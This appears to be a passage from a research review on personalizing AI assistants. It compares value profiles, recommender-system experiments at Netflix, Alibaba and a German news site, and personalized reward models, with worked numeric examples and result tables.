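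Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, are more optimistic about short descriptions. They had a language model use some of a person's past ratings to write a value profile, a few lines of text about what the person seems to care about, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They also trained versions of this model that were given demographics, the raw ratings, or no information about the person instead, and tested each version on people it had not seen in training.

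Usable information measures how much a profile of a person improves a model's predictions of their ratings. For each rating, the model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If a profile raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the penalty falls by ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. The usable information in the profile is the average fall compared with a model that knows nothing about the person. This measure depends on the model that reads the profile, so a better model might extract more information from the same text.

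On the four large datasets, profiles that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from each rater's ratings kept more than 70% of the information that a second model could learn from the ratings themselves. The ratings may miss most of what makes a person different, so this result can be consistent with the much lower figures from Ahn and colleagues. The four datasets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, and in the moral one each "rater" is a value or a duty, not a person. The only dataset about people's preferences among chatbot responses was small, and its results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

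Giving the model all the demographic data on file about a person, such as age, gender and education, mostly led to small improvements that were not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where demographics worked better than the profiles. The demographic data there included political affiliation, which helps predict answers to political questions. Ahn and colleagues found a similar split. Their model recovered 13.4 points of question-specific variance on policy questions and 0.4 points on the rest.

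Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. On the toxicity and political datasets, eight groups predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for each person. The political groups largely separated liberals from conservatives. The toxicity groups separated people who are easily offended from people who are not, and cut across every demographic category. For judgments like these, an assistant might only need to work out which of a few groups a user belongs to. On hate speech and moral judgments, grouping lost much more of the information.

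### Does the average user represent anybody?

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers train assistants for an "average user" who matches no real person well. If 60% of users prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, the 40% get an assistant that doesn't suit them. The same user may also be in the minority on formality and detail, so the mismatches add up. The annotators who supply the preference data are a few thousand people, mostly Western, educated and English-speaking, while the users number in the billions. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in one size. If so, personalization would help people with unusual tastes without making the assistant worse for everyone else.

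Whether the default suits nobody depends on how tastes are distributed. In the 60/40 example, it suits 60% of users perfectly. For a compromise to please no one, tastes must be split more like those in the earlier example, where most users strongly prefer either long or short summaries and pooled training picks a medium length. Gârbacea assumes such a pattern when illustrating the argument, with users in separate clusters and the average in the empty space between them. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Castro and colleagues assume, more people are near the average than anywhere else.

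The argument is stronger when we count many traits. If users split 60/40 on each of ten unrelated traits, a default that follows the majority matches the typical user on six traits and matches only 0.6% of users on all ten. If they split 90/10, it matches the typical user on nine and 35% of users on all ten. So Gârbacea is right that almost nobody is average in every way, but how badly a default fits people depends on how evenly they split on each trait.

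In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked AI models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

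Noise could produce a similar result. The average user in the study had sent about 59 queries, which gives each of 20 models around six votes. If a model's true win rate is 50%, six votes will often put it at 33% or 67%, so people with identical tastes would end up with quite different rankings. Two scoring methods also gave very different correlations from the same votes, which suggests that there were too few votes. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the difference between people is stable. Some of that stable difference would still come from what people ask about, since a programmer and a history enthusiast may favor different models without differing in taste.

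On many tasks, people mostly agree. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of preferences between responses from two models. When one answer is plainly better, a single default can serve nearly everyone. But agreement depends on which responses are compared. As assistants improve, fewer pairs will differ clearly in quality, and people may choose by taste more often.

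*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements between annotators in two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. Annotators favored opposite responses in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which all preferences were slight. They strongly preferred opposite responses less often, in 11% and 15% of pairs respectively.

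Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of these disagreements and labeled the causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting to 20% and 32%. They take this as evidence that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than noise. These causes are plausible, but each annotator judged each pair only once, so we don't know whether someone who chose the longer answer would do so again.

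In about a fifth of cases, the request was ambiguous. For example, when a user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described what such a server does and the other began acting as one. An annotator's choice may depend on what they thought the user meant, which the assistant could find out by asking about the task, without knowing anything about the user's tastes.

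Errors and broken output contributed to another 14% and 24% of disagreements, sometimes because an annotator had missed a mistake. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone and personalize features such as tone, length, format and technical level. But an assistant that learned from every choice could mistake a user's failure to spot an error for a preference.

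## How much has personalization added in recommender systems?

A recommender system chooses which items to show each person, usually from records of what that person and others have watched, bought or clicked. Most tests of personalized assistants use simulated users or paid annotators, but Netflix, Alibaba and a German news site have tested personalized recommendations on their own customers, sometimes millions at a time. The reported gains range from a few percent to a fivefold increase in sales, largely because the studies compare personalization with very different alternatives.

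### From averages to individual tastes

The simplest recommender shows everyone the most popular items. This is a population default, and each step beyond it uses more information about the user. The Netflix Prize, a contest Netflix announced in 2006, gives a good measure of how much these steps help with one task, predicting how many stars a person will give a film. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers and offered $1 million to the first team that could cut the prediction error of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. It used the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

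In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain the basic method by predicting how a customer named Joe would rate the film *Titanic*. Suppose the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. Joe's predicted rating is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

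Each user's adjustment is shrunk toward zero, more strongly when the user has rated few films. In one simple version from Koren (2009), *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, which describes part of the winning entry, the adjustment is the sum of the user's deviations from the films' averages, divided by the number of ratings plus 10. If Joe's ratings average 0.6 stars below the films' averages, his adjustment is −0.3 after 10 ratings and −0.54 after 90.

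Knowing that Joe is harsh improves the predictions but doesn't help choose a film for him, because it lowers all his predicted ratings equally. Matrix factorization adds his tastes. It gives every film and every user a list of numbers, called factors, and predicts

rating = overall average + film adjustment + user adjustment + (film factors · user factors)

The last term multiplies each film factor by the matching user factor and adds the results. Suppose one factor stands for seriousness and another for romance. If *Titanic* has the values 0.5 and 1, and Joe has 0.4 and −0.6, the term is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and his predicted rating falls from 3.9 to 3.5. Nobody chooses or labels the factors in advance. The system finds the values that best fit the known ratings, with a penalty on large values to avoid overfitting to a handful of ratings.

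The table shows each method's error on the same held-back ratings. The figure for film averages comes from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), and most of the others come from Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009).

| Basis of the prediction | Error (stars) |
|---|---|
| Film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Film and user averages | 0.9799 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
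| Matrix factorization with 200 factors | 0.9009 |
| The same, plus which films the user chose to rate | 0.8911 |
| The same, plus changes over time | 0.8799 |
| Target for the prize | 0.8563 |

The error falls by about 17% between film averages and the best single model in the table, but much of this drop is unrelated to taste. In squared error, used so that the steps add up, 45% of the improvement comes from the user averages, which only measure how generously each person rates films.

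A better default also closes part of the gap. Koren improved the averages by letting them change over time, allowing for each user's rating scale, and adding a term for each day a user rated films, since a person's ratings on the same day tend to cluster. The error fell to 0.9555. Including the number of films the user rated that day reduced it to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's 0.9514. But the model doesn't include which kinds of films a person likes, so, as Koren notes, it cannot personalize recommendations.

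The best model in the table reduces squared error less than half as much from this stronger baseline as from the simple averages. That comparison may slightly understate the benefit of personalization, because the number of films someone rates in a day seems to carry some information about their taste. Koren suspects that people who rate many films at once mostly remember the ones they loved or hated. Most of the benefit of counting ratings disappeared once the model included individual tastes.

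The accuracy of predicted ratings is also only an indirect measure of good recommendations. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* argues that rating error is a suitable measure for a contest, but that a system showing people a short list is better judged by whether the right items are near the top. Neither measure shows what people would have watched if they had seen a different list.

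### What targeting adds at Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate this with a model of viewers' choices. Each day, a user either watches one title or watches nothing. The appeal of title j to user i on day t is

appeal = (user's current tastes · title's characteristics) + recommendation bonus + chance

The model estimates the user's tastes from their viewing history and the titles' characteristics from who watches what. A title gets the bonus only if it is among the user's recommendations, and the size of the bonus depends on the title and where it appears on the page. The probability that the user watches a title is proportional to e raised to the title's appeal, excluding the random term, as in the Bradley–Terry model but with thousands of options, including watching nothing.

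The main difficulty in measuring a recommendation's effect is that Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so they might have watched without it. Netflix also adds some random variation to its recommendations so that it can learn from the results. Zielnicki and colleagues use this variation to estimate how much a recommendation adds to viewing. They assume that once they account for the data the recommender had about a user, the remaining differences in what it showed are unrelated to what the user wanted.

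The researchers fitted the model to data from about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, then checked it against a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of titles more prominent and others less. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The researchers then simulated three replacements for the current system.

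| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles dominate.

Matrix factorization, which Netflix was already using a decade earlier, recovers eight of the twelve points that separate popularity ranking from the current system. The remaining four points could be an overestimate, because Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of the method. All three losses could also be underestimates, because the researchers assumed in their simulation that people would trust worse recommendations as much as the current ones.

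Even so, a 12% loss is small compared with the share of viewing that starts from recommendations, which *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 80%. Most of that viewing would still happen with a popularity list, because people would watch something else or search for the same title. Counting every play that starts from a recommendation would therefore greatly exaggerate what personalization adds.

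Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why people watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. They start with the gap between two probabilities: that a user whom Netflix picked for a title watches it after seeing the recommendation, and that an average user watches it without one. They divide the gap into three parts:

- Selection (51.3%) is the part that would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picked people who were already more likely to watch.
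- Exposure (6.8%) is the increase from recommending the title to an average user.
- Targeting (41.9%) is the additional increase that comes from recommending it to the people Netflix picked.

Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, the percentages imply numbers like these:

| Viewers per 1,000 users | Without the recommendation | With it |
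|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users Netflix picked | 16 | 30 |

The recommendation adds 14 viewers among the people Netflix picked and 2 among average users, so most of its effect depends on reaching the right people. The difference between 30 and 1 overstates that effect, because 15 of the 29 extra viewers would have watched anyway. The exact split depends on the model, in which a recommendation gives a title the same bonus for every user. Targeting can matter in the model only because that bonus has more effect on someone who already finds the title appealing.

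### Why titles of middling popularity gain most

Targeting helps moderately popular titles more than hits or obscure ones. A hit appeals to so many people that it matters less who sees the recommendation. A moderately popular title, such as a crime drama with a loyal audience, appeals strongly to a sizable minority, many of whom might never find it on their own. An obscure title could also have devoted fans, but Netflix has too little data to find them.

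Aridor and colleagues turn this into a simple model. Each user has one best title, which may be a hit, a middling title or a niche one. The recommender either identifies it or falls back on the hit, much as an assistant falls back on its default. Users who prefer the hit already receive it, so the benefit of a better recommender depends on how many users prefer each of the other kinds and how much more often the recommender finds their best title. Suppose middling titles are best for 40% of users and niche titles for 10%. If the recommender identifies both kinds 10 percentage points more often, 4% of all users gain a better match among the middling titles and only 1% among the niche ones.

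In Castro and colleagues' model, users can describe what they want, and those furthest from the average gain most from departing from the default. A recommender has to infer preferences from behavior, and it has less evidence from similar people when a user's tastes are unusual. People with moderately unusual tastes may therefore gain more from personalized recommendations than those with very unusual tastes.

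Aridor and colleagues tested the idea in a 60-day experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the starting recommendation algorithm, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. Both groups had personalized recommendations, so the experiment measures the value of better personalization rather than of personalization itself.

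The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37%, days with at least one play by 0.21%, and the number of different titles people watched by 1.2%. Recommendations and viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles toward those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, while the bottom half's share hardly changed. None of the improvements was designed to promote moderately popular titles, so the shift is good evidence for the explanation.

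The 0.21% gain is about a twentieth of the 4% that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to the advance over matrix factorization. This gain is substantial for two months of routine work on a mature system, but a subscriber would hardly notice it. For someone who watches on 200 days a year, it would add less than half a day.

It is also unclear whether people enjoyed what they watched any more. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly, as did the share they watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because better recommendations led people to watch extra titles that they liked somewhat less than their usual choices. When the researchers tried to correct for these extra titles, they couldn't tell whether the match between people and titles had improved or worsened.

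### What happened when Alibaba removed personal data

A much larger effect comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, removed personal data from the home page recommendations of 555,800 randomly chosen customers to simulate a strict privacy law. Other customers still got recommendations based on data such as their demographics and what they had browsed, clicked and bought.

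Customers without personalized recommendations clicked on recommended products 75% less often, and the value of their purchases was 81% lower, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from USC Marshall, the business school of one of the researchers. Personal data therefore multiplied clicks by four and sales by about five.

The recommendations also became more concentrated on a few products. Niche sellers lost the most, while large, well-known sellers were little affected. Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, people from smaller cities and towns, and those newer to the site. The last result is slightly surprising, since Alibaba had less data on newer customers. They may have depended more on the home page because they didn't yet know where else to look.

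This effect is probably so much larger than the 12% at Netflix partly because Alibaba offers a wider range of products. A list of popular films contains something that many people would watch tonight, but a list of popular products might contain a phone case, diapers and a rice cooker, and most people need none of them today. Recent browsing can show that a customer is looking for a tent this week, so Alibaba lost information about what people were currently shopping for as well as about their tastes.

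The measures differ too. The Netflix figure covers all viewing, including titles people find by searching, while Alibaba's fall in clicks covers only recommended products, and customers could still search for products themselves. The alternatives to personalization also differed. Alibaba's experiment removed data from an existing personalized system, and a company that had to work without personal data for years would presumably build a better impersonal system.

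### Editors against an algorithm

The alternative to personalization was much stronger in an experiment at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared an algorithm with professional editors who chose one home page for everybody. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018.

On each visit, the reader saw at random either the editors' page or one on which the algorithm had chosen the fourth article. The algorithm picked from about 80 articles that the editors had already put on the home page. It used the reader's past clicks and what other people were currently reading to estimate which category of news the reader was most likely to click on. For a new reader, it used only what other people were reading.

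Claussen and colleagues found that, across all visits, the algorithm's choice received 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors' choice. When they compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's choice received about 4% more. The second comparison leaves out people who visited only once, about whom the algorithm knew nothing.

The result depended heavily on how often the reader had visited before. The editors did better up to about three visits, and the algorithm was ahead from about five. By 50 visits, the algorithm's choice received 18.5% more clicks, and the advantage hardly grew after that, even though some readers had made more than a thousand visits. The break-even point is somewhat uncertain, since an earlier version of the study put it at around ten visits (Aeppel, *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*).

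The article in the fourth position received only about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits, so an 18.5% increase adds roughly five clicks. That position accounts for about 3% of the site's clicks, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an algorithm arranged the whole page.

With no personal data, the algorithm did about as well as the editors for readers with typical interests and clearly worse for readers with unusual ones. Readers with unusual interests gained more from each additional visit. After many visits the algorithm beat the editors for both groups, though still by more for typical readers. Data from additional users helped only readers with typical interests. Similarly, Netflix's recommender had trouble finding the audience for niche titles.

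Old data also lost value quickly. Because of a programming error, the algorithm went a week without new information about readers' clicks, and its choices fell behind the editors'. The drop was smaller for readers with a long history. Old film ratings seem to keep their value longer. Koren tried giving them less weight, but the predictions were best when old and new ratings counted equally. A person's taste in films can last for years, but much of their interest in the news depends on what is happening that week.

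The editors did better on days with surprising news, when past clicks were a poor guide. In the published version of the study, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%. An assistant could likewise rely on its default until it has enough evidence about a user, but how soon that happens depends on how it handles a cold start.

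The algorithm increased clicks but narrowed the range of topics that people read about. This narrowing grew as people visited more often, and it was larger for those who had read about few topics before the experiment.

### What carries over to assistants

The largest difference between a recommender and an assistant is that people tell an assistant what they want. A recommender has to predict what a visitor is interested in today, and much of its value depends on how well it does so. The physical therapist and the patient who ask about lower back pain have already supplied the topic, so the assistant only has to learn how much detail they want, which terms they know and what evidence they trust. The losses at Alibaba are therefore probably a poor guide to how much worse an assistant would be without personal data. They are more relevant to an assistant that suggests things before the user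 asks, such as a morning briefing or a gift for a relative.

The German experiment is closer to the case of AI assistants in one respect, because its default was good and a modern assistant's default answer is usually reasonable too. Both versions of the page drew on articles that skilled editors had chosen for a general audience. Compared with the default version, personalization helped regular readers modestly and hurt new ones.

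Assistants also write a new answer each time, which makes it harder to learn from other users. Netflix can compare Joe with thousands of people who have watched the same film, but two people rarely receive the same answer from a chatbot. With so few reactions to each answer, a system can't learn a list of factors for it and has to describe it by features such as length, tone and technical level.

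Zielnicki and colleagues had a similar problem with new titles that nobody had watched. They replaced the characteristics their model had learned from viewing with descriptions based mainly on tags written by people. The model then explained 65% of the variation in how viewing shifted in the experiment, down from 73%. The descriptions worked better than the learned characteristics when the model had data from fewer than about 30% of the 2 million users. Describing items by their features can therefore work fairly well, at least for films and shows, where professionals have spent years developing the tags.

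Writing each answer from scratch also lets an assistant serve people with unusual preferences without being limited by a catalog. Netflix can only recommend films that exist, but an assistant can write an explanation for a therapist who wants trial evidence, short sentences and no bullet points, even if nobody else wants that combination. The assistant still has to find out what each person wants.

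That can be difficult because assistants get little feedback, and many users never rate an answer. The Netflix Prize data contain more than 200 ratings per customer on average, while even the frequent Chatbot Arena voters whom Gârbacea and colleagues studied had sent only about 59 queries each.

A developer could instead learn from what people do after reading an answer, but this is often ambiguous. A follow-up question may mean that the user was interested, that the answer was unclear, or that they had planned to ask it all along. Koren and colleagues recommend weighting such indirect evidence by its reliability, so that repeated actions count for more than one-time actions. For example, an assistant would have better evidence that a user prefers short answers if the user shortened every answer before sending it to a colleague than if they did so on only one afternoon.

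Users can also give an assistant much richer feedback than a click. An assistant can learn more from "Always give me the dose and the trial" than a news site can from dozens of visits, so the thresholds of 5 and 50 visits can't be converted into numbers of chats. A slowdown like the one after 50 visits may still occur, since an assistant that already knows a user's job and preferred level of detail has less to learn from the next conversation. How soon it occurs will depend on how varied the user's requests are. If preferences are as specific to each question as Ahn and colleagues found in surveys, someone who asks about cooking, taxes and physics may keep revealing new ones for a long time.

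Nearly all the gains in these studies are in viewing, clicks or purchases. Zielnicki and colleagues expect that users who stay with Netflix longer are generally better off, but they decline to estimate how much users benefit. The link between use and benefit is even weaker for assistants. A patient who gets a clear answer about back pain may close the app after one message, while someone who gets a confusing answer sends three more. If a developer treated more messages as success, personalization could lead the assistant to give that patient the confusing answer.

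## How much is gained by training a model on each user's preferences?

A developer can score an assistant's answers for each user, much as a recommender system scores the items in a catalog, by fitting a reward model to that person's choices. These models predict choices far better than a single model trained on everyone's data when researchers simulate users whose tastes conflict. With choices from real people, the gain shrinks to a few percentage points, and several published methods do worse than the single model.

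### Ways to model one user

The most direct design is to train a separate reward model for each user on only that user's comparisons. With enough comparisons, the model for the physical therapist who asks about back pain could fit any taste the therapist has. But it would also have to learn from the therapist's few comparisons that people dislike errors and rambling, which it could have learned from other users' data.

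Most other designs share what users have in common. A simple version trains one reward model for everyone and puts a user ID at the start of the prompt. A more flexible version gives the model a user embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts for each user, much like the user factors in the Netflix models. Dong and colleagues tested a version whose training objective mixes a user-specific term with a shared one:

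loss = −[α × ln P(choice, given the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × ln P(choice, given a generic embedding)]

The first term trains the model to predict the therapist's choice using the therapist's embedding, and the second trains it to predict the same choice using the generic embedding, which doesn't identify the user. Because everyone's choices train the generic embedding, it comes to represent the population default. Suppose α is 0.5, and the model gives the therapist's choice a probability of 80% with the therapist's embedding and 55% with the generic one. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.41, and training can lower it by improving either prediction. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pooled training, and setting it to 1 removes the second term.

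Another design infers a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarizes a user's tastes. An encoder network computes these numbers from some of the user's past choices, and a second network uses them to score new answers. All users share both networks, so the system can handle someone whose choices were not in the training data.

In low-rank designs, such as the one in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. Suppose one function measures detail and another measures reassurance. One answer about back pain scores 2 for detail and 0 for reassurance, and a gentler one scores 0.5 and 1.5. If a therapist's weights are 1 for detail and 0.2 for reassurance, the rewards are 2 for the detailed answer and 0.8 for the gentler one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the therapist will then pick the detailed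 answer 77% of the time. A patient with weights of 0.2 and 1 will pick the gentler answer 77% of the time. Once the shared functions exist, the system has to estimate only two weights for each new user.

All of these models score answers, so they affect what a user reads only if the system uses the scores to pick among drafts, steer the writing, or train the assistant. A per-user adapter has a more direct effect because it changes the model that writes the answers. A developer can train the adapter on text the user has written.

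### Eight methods on the same data

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the three datasets described earlier: Reddit TL;DR, which has choices by five human annotators, and PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, which use simulated users. They tested the designs above, as well as putting a user's three most relevant past choices in a language model's prompt, and Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a module to predict a user's choices from a few examples. The table shows how many choices each method predicted correctly after training on the most data.

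| Method | Reddit TL;DR (people) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 65% | 62% | 51% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| One pooled model | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| User ID in the prompt | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Latent variable | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| GPO | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Separate model per user | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| User embedding with a shared term | 68% | 88% | 86% |

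Training on each user's preferences helps more when users disagree more. Compared with the pooled model, the best method adds 37 points on P-SOUPS, which was designed to have users with opposite tastes, 14 on PersonalLLM, and 4 on Reddit TL;DR. The choice of method also matters most when users disagree most. Dong and colleagues report that methods differ by as much as 36%, close to the difference in the P-SOUPS column.

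An embedding model trained on all users together beat separate models by 6 points on two of the datasets and by 2 on the third, but it needed a lot of data. With 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, it predicted only 55% of choices, while separate models predicted 74%. It was ahead with 10,000 comparisons, but even 1,000 is far more than most people would ever make.

Only the Reddit column has human choices, and there the best method beat an off-the-shelf reward model by just 3 points. Improving the default might help more. By the rough estimate given earlier, a vote of the other four annotators would match about 77% of an annotator's choices, but the pooled model predicts 64%. A model that captured what these annotators agree on could gain up to 13 points without using any information about the individual.

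The benefit also varies by user, which averages don't show. One of PersonalLLM's eight simulated users disagrees with the majority vote two times out of three. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, the embedding model 57%, and a separate model 71%. For six of the other seven users, the embedding model did better than a separate one. Sharing data helps people whose tastes resemble other people's, but it can pull the predictions for an unusual user toward everyone else's.

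### The personalization tax

Training a reward model on one person's preferences may make it worse at things it previously did well. To measure this, Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already gave higher scores to safe answers and sound reasoning, trained it further on the three datasets, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with a known better answer.

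| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a personalization tax and report that it reaches 20%. They found no such loss in the separate models trained on Reddit TL;DR, where there was little personal taste to learn. On the two simulated datasets, where personal training improved predictions the most, safety and reasoning both fell.

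But pooled training on the same data did more damage than personalized training in every case, so personalization can't be the main cause. Any further training on narrow data can erode what a model learned before. The pooled P-SOUPS model probably degraded most because its training data contained contradictory labels, with one simulated user choosing the answer that another rejected. The results also concern reward models, which judge text written by others, and an assistant steered by such a model might lose less, particularly if it has other safeguards.

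*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another method for training personalized reward models, warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may overfit it and amplify extreme preferences. With so little feedback, the assistant can also more easily find answers that score well but aren't what the user wants. As one remedy, the paper suggests pairing the personal reward model with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers, so that the user's preferences affect only the choice among the remaining ones.

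### Results with more human data

Later studies used choices by many more people, and many of the personalized methods did badly. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained reward models on PRISM conversations with 1,232 people, who had made about 22 comparisons each. They then adapted the models to 139 new people, who had made about 15 comparisons each, and held back some of those comparisons for testing. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 77.9% of the held-back choices. The best of seven personalized methods predicted 74.3%, and the others 53% to 71%.

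The difference between the pooled model and the best personalized one is within the reported margins of error, but most of the other personalized models were clearly worse. Pooling doesn't always work well either, since a second pooled design reached only 62%. The likely problem with personalization here is that a dozen or so choices, many of which people would not repeat if asked again, are too few to estimate a person's taste. Rezk and colleagues got much better results on a version of the Reddit data in which users had one of two opposite style preferences and each new user supplied 100 comparisons. The best personalized model predicted 87% of choices in that version, compared with 74% for the pooled one.

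A newer method does beat the pooled model on human choices. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read some of a user's past choices, write a short description of the person and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, and score the answers by those criteria. They tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena and PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for requests suited to personalization. All the models in the table are based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

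| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier personalized methods | 57–58% | 57–58% |
| One pooled model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Written criteria for each user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| The same, averaged over 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The method adds 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. If the system scores each answer 24 times, the gains rise to about 9 and 5. Some of the improvement may come from more careful judging rather than from knowing the user, because the new model reasons in writing before it gives a score, while the pooled model outputs a number directly.

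Of the 24 scorings, 16 use the user's own history and 8 use the histories of similar people. When Zhang and colleagues used only the similar people's histories, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, no better than pooling. Adding eight more similar people to the best combination also lowered accuracy. Similar people's histories can refine an estimate of a user's taste, but they were a poor substitute for the user's own.

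On the *Personalized RewardBench* test, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right in at most 75.9% of cases without information about the user. When given the user's actual criteria for the request, it was right in 98–99% of cases. It could easily apply the criteria, and the difficulty was working out what they were. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate on average, because they had never learned to connect old questions with new ones. Using a second model trained to infer likely criteria from the history removed the loss and often produced a small gain.

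Personalized reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 49–68% on this benchmark. This is weak evidence against per-user training because each user in the benchmark has a single question. With no record of choices to train on, the researchers had to rework methods that normally store something for each user. The 76% also overstates how well models identify personal preferences, because part of the score comes from spotting the answer that is better for anyone. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet the criteria and one to avoid them, and human annotators gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

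### When other users' choices help

Low-rank models work only if the system learns the right shared functions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves when this is possible, using a measure called regret, the reward a user loses because the system ranks the wrong answer first. If users are diverse enough, total expected regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the system runs. Otherwise, for any learning method in a broad class, it grows in the worst case at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

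Suppose half the users give detail and reassurance a weight of 1 each, and the other half give them a weight of 2 each. The second half feel more strongly, but everyone cares only about the sum of the two qualities. If the system rates an answer one point too high on detail and one point too low on reassurance, the errors cancel for everyone, so no number of user choices will reveal them. Adding some users who care only about detail would expose the errors.

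In general, it is enough that no combination of the shared functions is invisible to every user. Mathematically, if λ is a user's list of weights, the average of λλᵀ across users must be a matrix of full rank. In the example, the first population gives

G = ½ [1 1; 1 1] + ½ [4 4; 4 4] = [2.5 2.5; 2.5 2.5]

This matrix has a determinant of zero, so it fails the test. The exact condition is less strict than the test, because a blind spot matters only if it could change which answer is best for someone. Disagreement between users, which pooled training treats as noise, therefore makes the shared structure learnable. This fits the P-SOUPS results, where users with opposite tastes on each trait gained the most from joint learning.

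Even a system that fails the condition could lose very little per answer, because a logarithm only doubles between 1,000 and 1,000,000 interactions. The theorem also assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. Many real choices are closer than that. In the retest described earlier, people who had called an answer "slightly better" chose it again only 59% of the time. Kang gets a similarly fast learning rate for a fixed dataset from the margin and some technical conditions, without assuming diversity, so it is unclear how much diversity adds once those conditions hold.

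In Kang's simulation, regret leveled off as predicted, but the system had 400,000 interactions with 10 users. That is about 40,000 choices per person, compared with 22 in PRISM.

### Do better reward models produce better answers?

Predicting which of two answers someone prefers is only useful if it improves the answers they receive. One way to do this is to use a personal reward model while the language model generates an answer. At each step, the system adds the personal reward to the language model's score for each likely next token (a word or part of one) and picks the token with the highest total.

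Rezk and colleagues found that reward models that predict preferences accurately often steer a language model badly. On the Reddit data, a method with a small network for each user predicted 77% of choices by itself. When its score was combined with the language model's, it ranked the preferred response higher only 50–55% of the time, compared with 62–65% for the language model alone. A low-rank method kept nearly all of its accuracy when the scores were combined. Across methods, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after combining scores was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 would mean that the methods stayed in the same order.

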